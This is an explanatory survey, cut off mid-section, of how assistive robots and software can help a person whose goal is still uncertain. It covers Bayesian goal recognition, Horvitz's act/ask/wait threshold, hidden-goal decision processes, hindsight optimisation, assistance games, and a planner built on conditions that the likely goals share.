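# Helping a person whose goal is still unclear: working on what the likely goals share, and the cost of helping towards the wrong one

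## Helping someone whose goal is not yet clear

A robot or software assistant often has to act before it knows what the person it works with is trying to do. *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Freedman, Levine and colleagues, describes a household robot that sees a person take blueberries out of the refrigerator. From that alone, the robot can't tell whether the person is going to bake a pie, blend a smoothie or do something else. If it knew the goal was a pie, it could preheat the oven and fetch the pie plate. In the paper's example, that sort of help cuts the job from nine steps to six.

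Roboticists study this problem in shared autonomy, where a person and an assistant control a task or machine together. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, study goal recognition, which means inferring a person's goal from the actions observed so far.

The robot in the kitchen has roughly four options. It can wait until the person's behaviour reveals the goal, ask what the goal is, or assume the most likely goal and start on it. It can also do work that several likely goals share, such as rinsing the berries and clearing the counter, and leave the rest until the person does something that only one of the goals would explain.

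### What each option risks

Many assistants are designed to wait before helping. In the usual version, which roboticists call predict-then-act, the assistant gives no help until its confidence in one goal passes a threshold, then helps with that goal alone. The help may then come very late. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) had people steer a robot arm towards one of several bites of food on a plate. A predict-then-act assistant took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold, and it helped for only 31% of the time. The bites were close together, so a fork moving towards one was also moving towards most of the others. In *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, Freedman and Zilberstein (2017) worry that an assistant may recognise the goal too late to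 compute a response.

Asking interrupts the person, who has to stop and answer. Freedman, Levine and colleagues expect a robot that needs constant instruction to be less helpful than one that infers intent by watching. Some goals are also hard to put into words. Javdani and colleagues give the example of goals on a continuum, such as the exact spot for putting an object down or the size of a bite, and they cite earlier work suggesting that explicit communication makes collaboration less effective. Even so, *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats clarification as particularly important when plausible readings of a request would lead to substantially different commitments. For example, a good time to ask would be just before the berries go into the blender. Asking helps much less when the person has not yet decided what they want.

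Acting on the most likely goal lets an assistant start helping at once, and if the guess is right, the person does as well as if the assistant had known the goal all along. But guesses from little evidence are often wrong. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with an older recogniser, which counts how many of a goal's unavoidable actions have already happened. The problems had 14.5 candidate goals on average. Given a tenth of the actions, the older recogniser named 1.3 goals on average, and the true goal was among them in 45% of problems. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, included the true goal in 47% of problems but named 4.6 goals on average. The tenth came from anywhere in the plan, which probably makes early guessing look more accurate than it is, since later actions tend to reveal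 more about the goal. Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found all four overconfident on sparse evidence. GPT-4o, for example, settled on a single goal when several others fitted the one observation just as well. An assistant that acts on such a guess commits early, treating one goal as certain while others remain likely, and if it is wrong, someone has to undo the work.

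Starting with work that the likely goals share, when there is any, avoids most of the delay of waiting and most of the risk of guessing wrong. Javdani and colleagues give the example of a robot hand and two objects. Moving forward helps with either object when the hand is some way back from both, even if they are equally likely to be the goal, but no movement helps with both when the hand is directly between them. In the kitchen, rinsing the berries helps with both a pie and a smoothie, while preheating the oven helps only with the pie. An assistant can look for such overlaps systematically. Freedman and Zilberstein use the term "necessities" for conditions that enough of the likely goals share.

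Shared work also depends on having the right candidate goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) states the usual assumption that the person's true goal is one of the candidates the robot has selected. If the person means to freeze the berries and freezing was not a candidate, rinsing them first is a nuisance.

### How the assistant forms a belief over goals

Choosing among these options takes some measure of which goals are likely. The usual one is a belief over goals: a probability for each candidate, with the probabilities adding up to one. The more evenly the belief spreads over a group of goals, the more ambiguous the situation, as Freedman and Zilberstein note in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*. Bayes' rule tells the assistant how to update the belief when it sees the person act:

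P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

Here G is a candidate goal and O is the sequence of actions observed so far. P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before seeing any actions. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing those actions if G is the goal. The constant α rescales the results so they add up to one.

The prior can come from experience. A robot that has watched the same person bake on previous mornings has reason to favour the pie. Many models start by treating all goals as equally likely, but human observers do not. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, showed 95 people maps from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and asked them to guess which of two targets a player was trying to reach. Where the player could reach only one of the targets, 61% of answers favoured that one before the player had made any move. Once the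 player had moved, the moves influenced answers most. A Bayesian model matched people's judgements well overall, so Bayes' rule is a fair description of how people infer each other's goals.

The likelihood is the harder part. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, obtain it from ordinary planning software. For each candidate goal they run the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and contains the observed actions in order, at cost c(G, O). The other finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal without complying with the observations, at cost c(G, not O). They then take the difference:

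Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

A low or negative Δ means that someone pursuing G loses little, or even gains, by doing what the person did. To turn the difference into a probability, Ramírez and Geffner assume that the odds of seeing O rather than not-O, given the goal, are exp(−βΔ). The two probabilities must add up to one, which gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

The positive constant β sets how strongly the assistant expects people to prefer cheap plans to expensive ones.

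Suppose the person takes out blueberries, and the candidate goals are a blueberry pie, a blueberry smoothie and plain toast, all equally likely at the start, with β equal to 1. Every plan for the pie or the smoothie needs blueberries, so the cost of a plan that avoids them is infinite, Δ is minus infinity, and the likelihood is 1 for both. Toast needs no blueberries, so taking them out adds one unnecessary step, Δ is 1, and the likelihood is about 0.27. After rescaling, the belief is 0.44 for the pie, 0.44 for the smoothie and 0.12 for toast. The observation makes toast less likely but doesn't separate the pie from the smoothie, which requires a different prior or another action.

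All of this assumes that people act near-optimally, or at least that more efficient plans are more likely than less efficient ones. This assumption is weaker than the one in Ramírez and Geffner's previous method, which ruled out every goal whose optimal plans did not fit the observations. In their example of the newer method, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six places, labelled A to F, by a route that is not the shortest. The method favours A, B and C up to the third step, and C and D after the seventh. It settles on E, the actual destination, only after the eleventh. An assistant that backed the leading candidate would have spent much of the walk helping towards the wrong place.

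Another weakness is that the method compares only one optimal plan of each kind. If four equally good plans lead to a goal and just one of them fits the observations, it treats the fit as an even chance, when one in four would be closer. People do reach the same goal by different good plans, and this can cause recognisers to make mistakes. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, generated five plans for one arrangement of blocks and hid half the actions in each. A leading recogniser that counts unavoidable actions identified the arrangement from only one of the five plans. This is an illustrative case, not an average, but across their full set of problems the recogniser also became less reliable as it saw fewer actions.

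People also don't plan everything in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) replaces the near-optimal actor with one who plans a little, acts, and plans again. This allows for a cook who starts in a poor direction because they didn't think far enough ahead.

### Why opening actions rarely settle the matter

Even a perfect recogniser watching a perfectly efficient person may have to wait to identify the person's goal. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures the longest possible wait as the worst-case distinctiveness of a setting. This is the largest number of opening actions that an optimal plan for one goal can share with an optimal plan for a different goal. In the paper's example, a traveller enters an airport hall and heads for either the domestic or the international gate. Both gates lie ahead, one to each side,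 and the traveller can walk four steps forward before an efficient route requires a turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

Once the assistant has seen more actions than the worst-case distinctiveness, at most one goal still has an optimal plan that fits them. This is guaranteed if the person acts optimally, actions have predictable effects, and the assistant sees every action. If the person dawdles, their goal can stay ambiguous for longer. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the measure to people who act less than optimally.

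Worst-case distinctiveness depends on the place and the list of goals, so a better recogniser does not lower it. A good prior may help the assistant judge which goal is more likely, but the opening actions do not help it tell the two goals apart. Suppose that the pie and the smoothie both call for blueberries, sugar and a lemon. An efficient cook may fetch all three before touching the butter or the yoghurt, so the worst-case distinctiveness of this kitchen is at least 3. Many everyday tasks also start with fetching and clearing that would suit several goals. Freedman, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction*, use the measure to explain why a person's first actions so often fit more than one goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) likewise attributes the unreliability of passive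 observation to overlapping action sequences.

How much a few visible actions narrow down the goal varies with the task. Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on a puzzle in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, in plans of ten to twelve actions. With a tenth of the actions visible, or about one action, six words tied as most likely. With half visible, 2.2 words tied, and with 70% visible, 1.3. In a different puzzle, about carrying keys around a grid, only 1.4 goals out of 7.5 tied with a tenth of the actions visible. These are averages over 15 problems each, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

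The overlap is also useful, because if both recipes need sugar and a lemon, the robot can fetch them without knowing which recipe the person is following.

### Two kinds of harm through unchosen goals

Freedman, Fung and colleagues warn that helping people towards goals "they did not select" can spoil the interaction and reduce their trust and willingness to work with the assistant. They give this as a reason for their design but don't support it with an experiment. The phrase could describe people who have chosen a different goal or people who have not yet chosen one.

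Suppose first that the person has settled on the pie and the robot starts making a smoothie. At best the robot wastes its own effort. Freedman, Levine and colleagues measure helpfulness as the cost of the task for the person alone minus its cost with the assistant, so a robot that boils water for spaghetti while the person bakes scores zero. The score turns negative when the robot gets in the way, for instance by holding the sugar or putting the blender where the person wants to roll out the pastry. Better goal recognition would prevent this kind of harm, because the person has a definite goal and the robot has misidentified it.

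The person may not have decided yet, or may change their mind. Freedman, Fung and colleagues observe that people sometimes change their minds partway through a task, and *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* also expects people to reconsider as the work goes on. If a robot purées the berries at this point, it rules out a pie that the person might still have chosen. Better goal recognition helps little here, because there may be no settled goal to recognise. Many methods leave this case out; Javdani and colleagues, for example, state that they take the person's goal as fixed. An undecided person needs to be able to reverse what the assistant did. If the robot has only taken out the blender, the person can put it back, but they can't use puréed berries in most pies.

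The helpfulness measure can represent this loss, though awkwardly. Freedman, Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that cuts the oven's power cord. The pie becomes impossible, so its cost with the robot is infinite and the robot's helpfulness is minus infinity. For uncertain cases they define expected helpfulness, an average over the possible plans weighted by their probabilities. This average falls to minus infinity if the robot makes any goal with a probability above zero impossible. That is too strict for a working kitchen, where using up the berries for anything rules out something else, so a designer would have to assign a finite penalty to each lost option. Leaving out the penalty is also a problem, because an assistant that scores its actions only against the most likely goal would count puréeing the berries as good help with a smoothie and ignore the lost pie.

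## What decision theory shows about helping when the goal is hidden

Decision theory evaluates an action by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A designer can use this to compare the benefit of helping early with the harm of helping towards the wrong goal.

### A threshold for acting

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out a simple version for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. LookOut considers a single goal, using the calendar, and estimates its probability p from the words in the message. Either the person has the goal or they don't, and either the program acts or it waits, so there are four outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility between 0 and 1 and compares two averages:

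Expected utility of acting = p · u(act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(act, no goal)

Expected utility of waiting = p · u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) · u(wait, no goal)

The two are equal at a threshold probability, p*. Above it the program should act, and below it the program should wait. Let B be the benefit of wanted help, u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal), and let C be the cost of unwanted help, u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Then

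p* = C / (C + B)

Suppose that for a person who wants the calendar, having the program open it scores 1 and opening it themselves scores 0.6. For a person who doesn't want it, being left alone scores 1 and seeing the calendar window pop up scores 0.4. Then B is 0.4, C is 0.6, and the program should act when p is above 0.6. Horvitz points out that the threshold depends on the circumstances. If the person is concentrating on something else, the unwanted window might score only 0.2, which raises the threshold to 0.67. If instead they are in a hurry, opening the calendar themselves might score 0.2, which lowers the threshold to 0.43.

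The program can also ask. A question usually scores a little worse than wanted help but much better than unwanted help. If asking scores 0.9 when the person has the goal and 0.8 when they don't, then with the original numbers the program should wait when p is below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. LookOut also lets people set the two thresholds directly, without stating utilities. In a 2026 lecture at the University of Wisconsin, Mutlu still teaches the three regions to design students as Act, Ask and Wait.

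The threshold determines whether to help, but an assistant can also choose how much help to give. When the goal is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly, because this gives the person a head start and leaves little to undo. His example is LookOut, which opens the calendar at the most relevant week if it can't determine a meeting's day and time. This helps with any appointment that week, while guessing Tuesday at three would help with only one. Horvitz doesn't report testing this approach against bolder guessing.

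### Why perfect help is hard to compute

LookOut makes one decision about one goal. In a longer task there may be many goals, each bit of help changes what can happen next, and each thing the person does is further evidence. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), model this situation as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. The hidden-goal version adds a finite set of goals, a prior probability for each goal, and a policy for the person, which gives the probability of each of their actions in every state under every goal. The rewards can also depend on the goal.

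The person and the assistant take turns. Both see the state, but only the person knows the goal, which stays the same throughout. The assistant tries to maximize the expected total reward and can use everything the person has done so far. In one of the paper's examples, a person walks through a grid of rooms towards a destination and the assistant opens doors. If the assistant knew the destination, it would face an ordinary decision process, but instead it faces one of several, one per goal, and can't see which.

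Fern and Tadepalli prove that finding the best help in this model is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. No known method solves it in polynomial time.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a job for an assistant. The puzzle is a formula of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ there is an x₄…", followed by a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause becomes a possible goal, and the person secretly picks one. The person then sets the "for every" variables at random, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables and earns a reward if the secret clause is true. Since the person's moves reveal nothing about the clause, the assistant can be sure of the reward only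 if it makes all the clauses true, whatever the person does. Finding help that serves every possible goal is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

Fern and Tadepalli call the constructed cases "quite pathological", mainly because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Real tasks are rarely this awkward. A cook's actions, for example, reveal much more about the goal while there is still time to help.

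### Offers that the person can refuse

Fern and Tadepalli therefore study a narrower model, in which the assistant makes an offer before each of the person's actions. Each offer matches one action the person could take. If that action suits the person's goal, they accept the offer by taking the action, and the assistant scores 1. If it doesn't, they take another action that does, and the assistant scores 0. An assistant that knew the goal would score 1 every time, so in this model regret, the shortfall against such an assistant, is the number of refused offers.

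Computing the best offers is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random, but a simple rule comes close to optimal. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done, with their prior probabilities unchanged. For each possible offer, it adds up the probabilities of the listed goals the offer would suit. It then makes the offer with the highest total. Fern and Tadepalli call this policy myopic because it looks only at the next offer.

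Under this rule, the assistant often starts with work that several likely goals share. Suppose the cook wants toast with probability 0.4, a blueberry pie with probability 0.3 and a blueberry smoothie with probability 0.3. Toast is the most likely single goal, but the pie and the smoothie both need blueberries and have a combined probability of 0.6, so the assistant first offers to fetch the blueberries.

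Each refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals on the list. To see why, suppose the assistant offers help with action a and the person does b instead.

- If a suited goals holding at least half of the total, the refusal rules all of them out, because the model assumes that people always accept help that suits them. At most half is left.
- If a suited goals holding less than half of the total, then so did b, since the assistant had chosen the offer with the highest total. The person did b, so only goals that b suits can stay on the list, and these hold less than half.

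After n refusals, the goals on the list have a total prior probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so P(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, which means that n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging this limit over all the goals gives

expected regret ≤ Σ P(g) · log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the prior in bits, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out the goal.

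With four equally likely goals, the entropy is 2 bits, so the assistant should expect at most two refusals. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, and the expected number of refusals is lower still because refusals come in whole numbers. A person with the most likely goal never refuses an offer. A person with one of the other goals refuses at most twice, since the first refusal leaves at most three goals and the second leaves one. Those other goals have a combined probability of 0.3, so the average is at most 0.6 refusals.

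No assistant can do very much better in general. Fern and Tadepalli describe a task shaped like a tree, where the person turns left or right at every fork and each route ends at a different goal. If all the goals are equally likely, any offer has an even chance of being wrong at each fork, so the expected regret is half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. For four goals this is 1, against an upper limit of 2; for 1,024 goals it is 5, against 10. They left open how far the gap between the expected regret and the upper limit can close.

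The way goals branch can matter more than the number of goals. Suppose there is one main route, and a single goal branches off it at each step. An assistant that always offers help along the main route will meet at most one refusal, whether there are four goals or a thousand, because the person leaves the route only once. Fern and Tadepalli prove a general version of this for people who have only one suitable action at each point in a predictable environment. They also show how to compute the lowest possible worst-case regret quickly from the shape of the tree. For such people, the myopic rule also achieves the best possible average, even in a random environment.

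A wrong prior raises the limit on the assistant's expected regret but doesn't remove it. If the assistant uses the prior Q when the true probabilities are P, the limit becomes Σ P(g) · log₂(1/Q(g)). Suppose the four goals are equally likely, but the assistant gives one of them 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The limit rises from 2 to about 2.62. An assistant that knows nothing about the prior can treat all the goals as equally likely. It will then never get more refusals than log₂ of the number of goals, whichever goal the person has.

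### When unwanted help is not free

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the person can ignore unwanted help without losing anything. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) state in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that unhelpful actions "never hurt the agent", meaning the person. In this model, an offer doesn't change the state of the world, so it can't use up an ingredient or make a goal unreachable. The assistant also has no reason to hold back, since a refused offer loses only the chance to make a better one.

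This fits autocomplete and suggested folders for saving a file quite well, but it fits a robot's physical help less well. If every unwanted offer annoyed the person by the same small amount, a designer could multiply the limit by that amount and still have a guarantee. But if a robot purées the berries when the person wanted a pie, no number of good offers makes up for the mistake. Another weakness is the assumption that people always accept suitable help and never act against their own goal. If the cook absent-mindedly picks up the bread, the rule permanently eliminates every blueberry recipe.

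*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) drops the assumption that mistakes are harmless. Its learner can do permanent damage, but it can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that the learner's regret and number of questions can both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question shrink towards zero. They may shrink slowly, because the main term in both upper bounds grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe the state. Leaving out constants, 10,000 steps would allow about 1,000 questions when n is 1, but more than 4,600 when n is 5.

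### Hindsight optimisation

When help does change the world, an assistant needs another shortcut. A common one is hindsight optimisation, also called QMDP. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced it for planning problems with a hidden state, and Javdani and colleagues used it in their experiments on shared autonomy.

It is easiest to describe with costs, which the assistant tries to keep low. Let b(g) be the probability that the assistant gives to goal g, and let V_g(π) be the expected cost of finishing the task if the goal is g and the assistant follows policy π. The best achievable cost is

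V(b) = min over π of Σ b(g) · V_g(π)

This is hard to compute because a single policy has to cope with every goal, including all the ways in which the belief might change along the way. Hindsight optimisation swaps the minimum and the sum:

V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) · min over π of V_g(π)

The assistant can now compute the best policy for each goal separately. The resulting estimate is never higher than the true cost, because using the best policy for each goal does at least as well as using one policy for all of them. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) states the equivalent result for rewards, where the estimate is never lower than the true value.

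To choose its next action, the assistant works out Q_g(a) for every goal g and action a. This is the cost of doing a now and then helping perfectly with g. It picks the action with the lowest average, Σ b(g) · Q_g(a), watches what the person does, updates its belief and starts again. The swap amounts to assuming that the goal will become known right after the next step. (The name varies: *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) uses "QMDP" for this method and "hindsight optimization" for one which assumes that the uncertainty never changes.)

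### When a shared step is best

Suppose the person wants either A or B, and the assistant can take a step towards A, a step towards B, or a step that helps somewhat with both. The table gives the cost that remains after each step, assuming perfect help from then on.

| Next step | Cost left if the person wants A | Cost left if the person wants B | Average when A has probability 0.5 | Average when A has probability 0.8 |
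|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Towards B | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Shared | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If p is the probability of A, a step towards A leaves 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p on average. This is less than 4 only when p is above 2/3. By symmetry, a step towards B is best when p is below 1/3. When p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the assistant should take the shared step, even though it isn't the best step for either goal. An assistant that always stepped towards the more likely goal would do worse in this range.

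The switch at 2/3 is Horvitz's threshold, with the shared step in place of waiting. Compared with the shared step, helping towards A gains 2 if the person wants A and loses 4 if they want B, so the threshold is 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3.

Suppose that helping towards the wrong goal also damages the person's trust, and that this adds a penalty of 6. A step towards A then leaves 2 if A is the goal and 14 if it isn't, or 14 − 12p on average. This beats the shared step only when it is less than 4, so the probability of A at which the assistant should switch rises to 5/6. The larger the penalty, the surer the assistant has to be before it commits. The 6 is made up, and a designer would need evidence about people to choose a realistic number.

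A useful shared step doesn't always exist. In an example from Javdani and colleagues, a robot hand is directly between two objects. If each object is 5 units away, moving 3 units towards A leaves 2 units if the person wants A and 8 if they want B, while staying still leaves 5 either way. At even odds, moving also leaves 5 on average, so it gains nothing, but once either object becomes slightly likelier, the hand should move towards it. With two goals arranged symmetrically like this, a shared step is worth taking only if it leaves less distance than the average of a right step and a wrong one. If the trust penalty adds 6 units for moving towards the wrong object, the hand should stay still until the probability of one object passes 3/4. Hindsight optimisation can therefore lead the hand to wait, provided that the designer has included a penalty for early commitment.

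Hindsight optimisation also avoids plans that would put a likely goal out of reach. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it with an assistant that picks one goal at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each goal is, and helps with that. In one puzzle with doors, keys and gems, the fastest plan for the most likely goal makes another likely goal unreachable. Hindsight optimisation keeps both within reach, because an unreachable goal adds a very high cost to the average it minimises. It does badly in a puzzle where the assistant has misread the person's goal, while the random assistant sometimes helps with the right goal by luck.

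### Why hindsight optimisation never gathers information

Neither asking the person a question nor pausing for the same length of time makes progress on the task, but a question gives the assistant an answer it can use afterwards. Hindsight optimisation assumes that the assistant will know the goal after the next step whatever it does, so it treats a pause as being just as informative as a question, and a pause saves the person the effort of answering. An assistant using this method therefore never has a reason to ask. For the same reason, it never chooses a physical action in order to learn about the goal from the person's reaction.

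This can lead to a bad choice. Take the A/B example at even odds, and suppose that asking comes to 4.5 in total, counting the delay, the effort of answering and the rest of the task. Suppose also that the person's behaviour after the shared step will reveal nothing, so the assistant has to guess. A right guess leaves 4 and a wrong one leaves 10, so the shared step leaves 7 on average. A step towards A or B leaves at least 5, so asking is best. Hindsight optimisation still takes the shared step, because it scores that step at 4.

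*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption "strong" and "crude", and the resulting policies inherently suboptimal. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* makes a similar criticism, but overstates the problem by adding that such methods take only actions that would be optimal if the hidden state were known. The shared step in the A/B example is a counterexample, since for either goal it is worse than a step directly towards that goal.

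The same optimism can cause repeated losses. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) describes a chooser who sees three items arrive one after another and has to accept or reject each without knowing its value. Suppose the first is worth 0.6 on average, and each of the others is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. Hindsight planning rejects the first item because it assumes the chooser will get the better of the other two, which is worth 0.75 on average. But the chooser has to pick between them blindly, which is worth only 0.5 on average. Each round loses another 0.1 on average, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An assistant could make the same mistake by passing up a modest but certain way to help because it expects to learn the goal soon.

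Javdani and colleagues accept the weakness for two reasons. First, a person steering a robot gives it input all the time, so the assistant gets information without any special effort. When the best action differs between goals, the person's movements soon show which goal they prefer. Second, an assistant that set out to gather information would have to push the robot to places where the person's choices would be most revealing, and earlier work suggests that people find it frustrating when a system treats them as a source of answers. These reasons are convincing for a joystick but weaker for a software agent that works alone for an hour after a single request.

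### When the goal will come out later

Hindsight optimisation gives exactly the right answer if the person is certain to reveal the goal at the next step whatever the assistant does. If they will reveal it later, the assistant has to plan for the wait. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies this case as "delayed specification". The person either does nothing or, in a single turn, tells the assistant everything about what they want. The paper shows that the best policy in the meantime trades off the assistant's expected reward under its current belief against its ability to pursue many possible goals once it hears from the person.

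An assistant that only looks for work the likely goals share ignores the second consideration. Suppose two jobs would each help with either a pie or a smoothie, but one uses the last clean bowl. The other is better because it leaves more options open. In the model, the person knows the goal all along but hasn't said what it is. The same trade-off also applies to a person who hasn't decided, as long as they eventually will and the assistant's probabilities match how likely they are to choose each goal.

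*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games in which the person can reveal the goal in one step without losing any reward. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows the goal. In the paper's example, the two build one of two shapes out of four blocks. The person places the first block, which doesn't reveal the shape. Both shapes have a block on top of the first and a block beside it, so the robot can safely add either one. If it adds the one on top, the squat shape then needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and the other on top.

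Now the person wants the squat shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone expects someone building the squat shape to do this every time, and someone building the tall shape to do it half the time. Its probability for the squat shape therefore rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). With b at 0.2, that is only 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. The person couldn't have prevented this, because putting a block on top would have made the squat shape impossible. The robot's shared step was harmless, but whenever b is below 1/3, its starting belief is too strong for a single action to correct, and it builds the tall shape whatever the person does.

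Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's own robot assumes that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. A person who wanted the tall shape would do slightly better to put their block on top, because that would make the goal clear, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the squat shape. It then builds the right shape, whatever it believed at the start, as long as it hadn't ruled that shape out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning is optimal whenever each goal has its own signals and the person can send one without any loss, and in those tasks the assumption behind hindsight optimisation is true.

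The proof applies only in the limit where the person always picks the best action, and the advantage that makes one action a better signal can be so tiny that a real person might not notice it. The proof also doesn't cover actions that are best for more than one goal, which excludes the opening of the block task itself and much of the fetching and clearing at the start of ordinary tasks.

### Learning to help over many exchanges

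The results so far mostly assume that the assistant already has a model of the person. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who have to learn to understand each other. In each of T rounds, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Other researchers have trained agents that play assistance games well in simulation, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning methods with a proof of how well they perform.

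Assistance regret measures success by comparing how well the person and assistant did with how well they would have done using the best fixed pair of habits, chosen in hindsight over all the rounds. One habit is how the person turns preferences into actions, and the other is how the assistant responds to each action. Regret in this field normally compares an assistant with one that knew the goal. If the person has fewer actions than preferences, even the best pair of habits will sometimes fail.

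Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, a pair can learn to earn at least a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the ideal pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows as T^(3/4), ignoring a logarithmic factor. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a change of habits, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall averages about 0.1 per round without the code and about 0.01 with it.

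The 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing help that suits several goals. Suppose a person has two signals and six possible preferences, and each of the assistant's responses satisfies some of the six. The assistant can attach one response to each signal, so the best choice is the two responses that together satisfy the most preferences. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. The more preferences the chosen responses already satisfy, the less another response adds, and this lets efficient methods guarantee 63% of the best coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient learning method can guarantee a larger fraction in assistance games unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of problems that most computer scientists think is false.

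The guarantee holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the pair has behaved, the pair can keep losing at a constant rate. With three preferences and two signals, for example, the adversary can limit the pair to success in half of the rounds, while the best fixed habits would have succeeded in at least two thirds. People's goals sometimes change in response to the help they get, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

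The proof also requires the person to follow a particular learning method, which involves keeping to one set of habits for long stretches so that the assistant can catch up. Real people may do this roughly with a familiar assistant, but that isn't enough for the proof to hold. The theory is also about many short exchanges, each with one action and one response. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction in which the preference stays the same, such as a morning spent baking a pie.

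## A planner that works on what the likely goals share

Hindsight optimisation requires an assistant to estimate the cost of each action under each goal. The necessities method needs only the conditions that make up each goal and the probability of each goal. It collects the conditions that enough of the likely goals share and gives them to an ordinary planner as its goal.

Freedman and Fukunaga (2015) outlined the idea in *Integration of Planning with Plan Recognition Using Classical Planners*, before anyone had built or tested it. Two years later, Freedman and Zilberstein turned it into a full method and showed that off-the-shelf planners can solve the resulting problems. Freedman, Fung and colleagues then made it part of PRETCIL ("Planning and Recognition Together Close the Interaction Loop"), a system that watches a person play a simple game and tries to help.

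### Scoring the conditions

Planners usually describe a goal as a list of conditions that must all hold at the end. Laying a table, for example, might require a plate at each place, a fork to its left and a glass above it. Freedman and Fukunaga give each condition p a score, its necessity:

N(p) = Σ P(G | O), added up over the goals G that include p

Here P(G | O) is the assistant's current probability for goal G, given the actions O it has seen. A necessity of 1 means that every goal with a probability above zero includes the condition, and a necessity of 0 means that none does. The designer picks a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and the assistant keeps every condition whose necessity is at least τ. These conditions are called the necessities, and together they form an intermediate goal.

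Freedman reasons in *Integrating Planning and Recognition to Close the Interaction Loop* that if the most likely tasks share some conditions, the person will need them whichever task it turns out to be. That is certain only when a condition's necessity, the probability that the person's goal includes it, is 1. At 0.8, there is a one in five chance that the goal doesn't include it.

The same score can guide an agent that isn't trying to help. In Freedman and Fukunaga's scheme, an opponent aims for the opposite of every condition that passes the threshold, while an independent agent adds the shared conditions to its own task. Freedman and Zilberstein (2018), in *Roles that Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition with Planning Can Play*, suggest using all three types in video games as enemies, companions who help the player, and background characters who shouldn't get in the way.

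### From watching to acting

PRETCIL puts the score to work in a loop:

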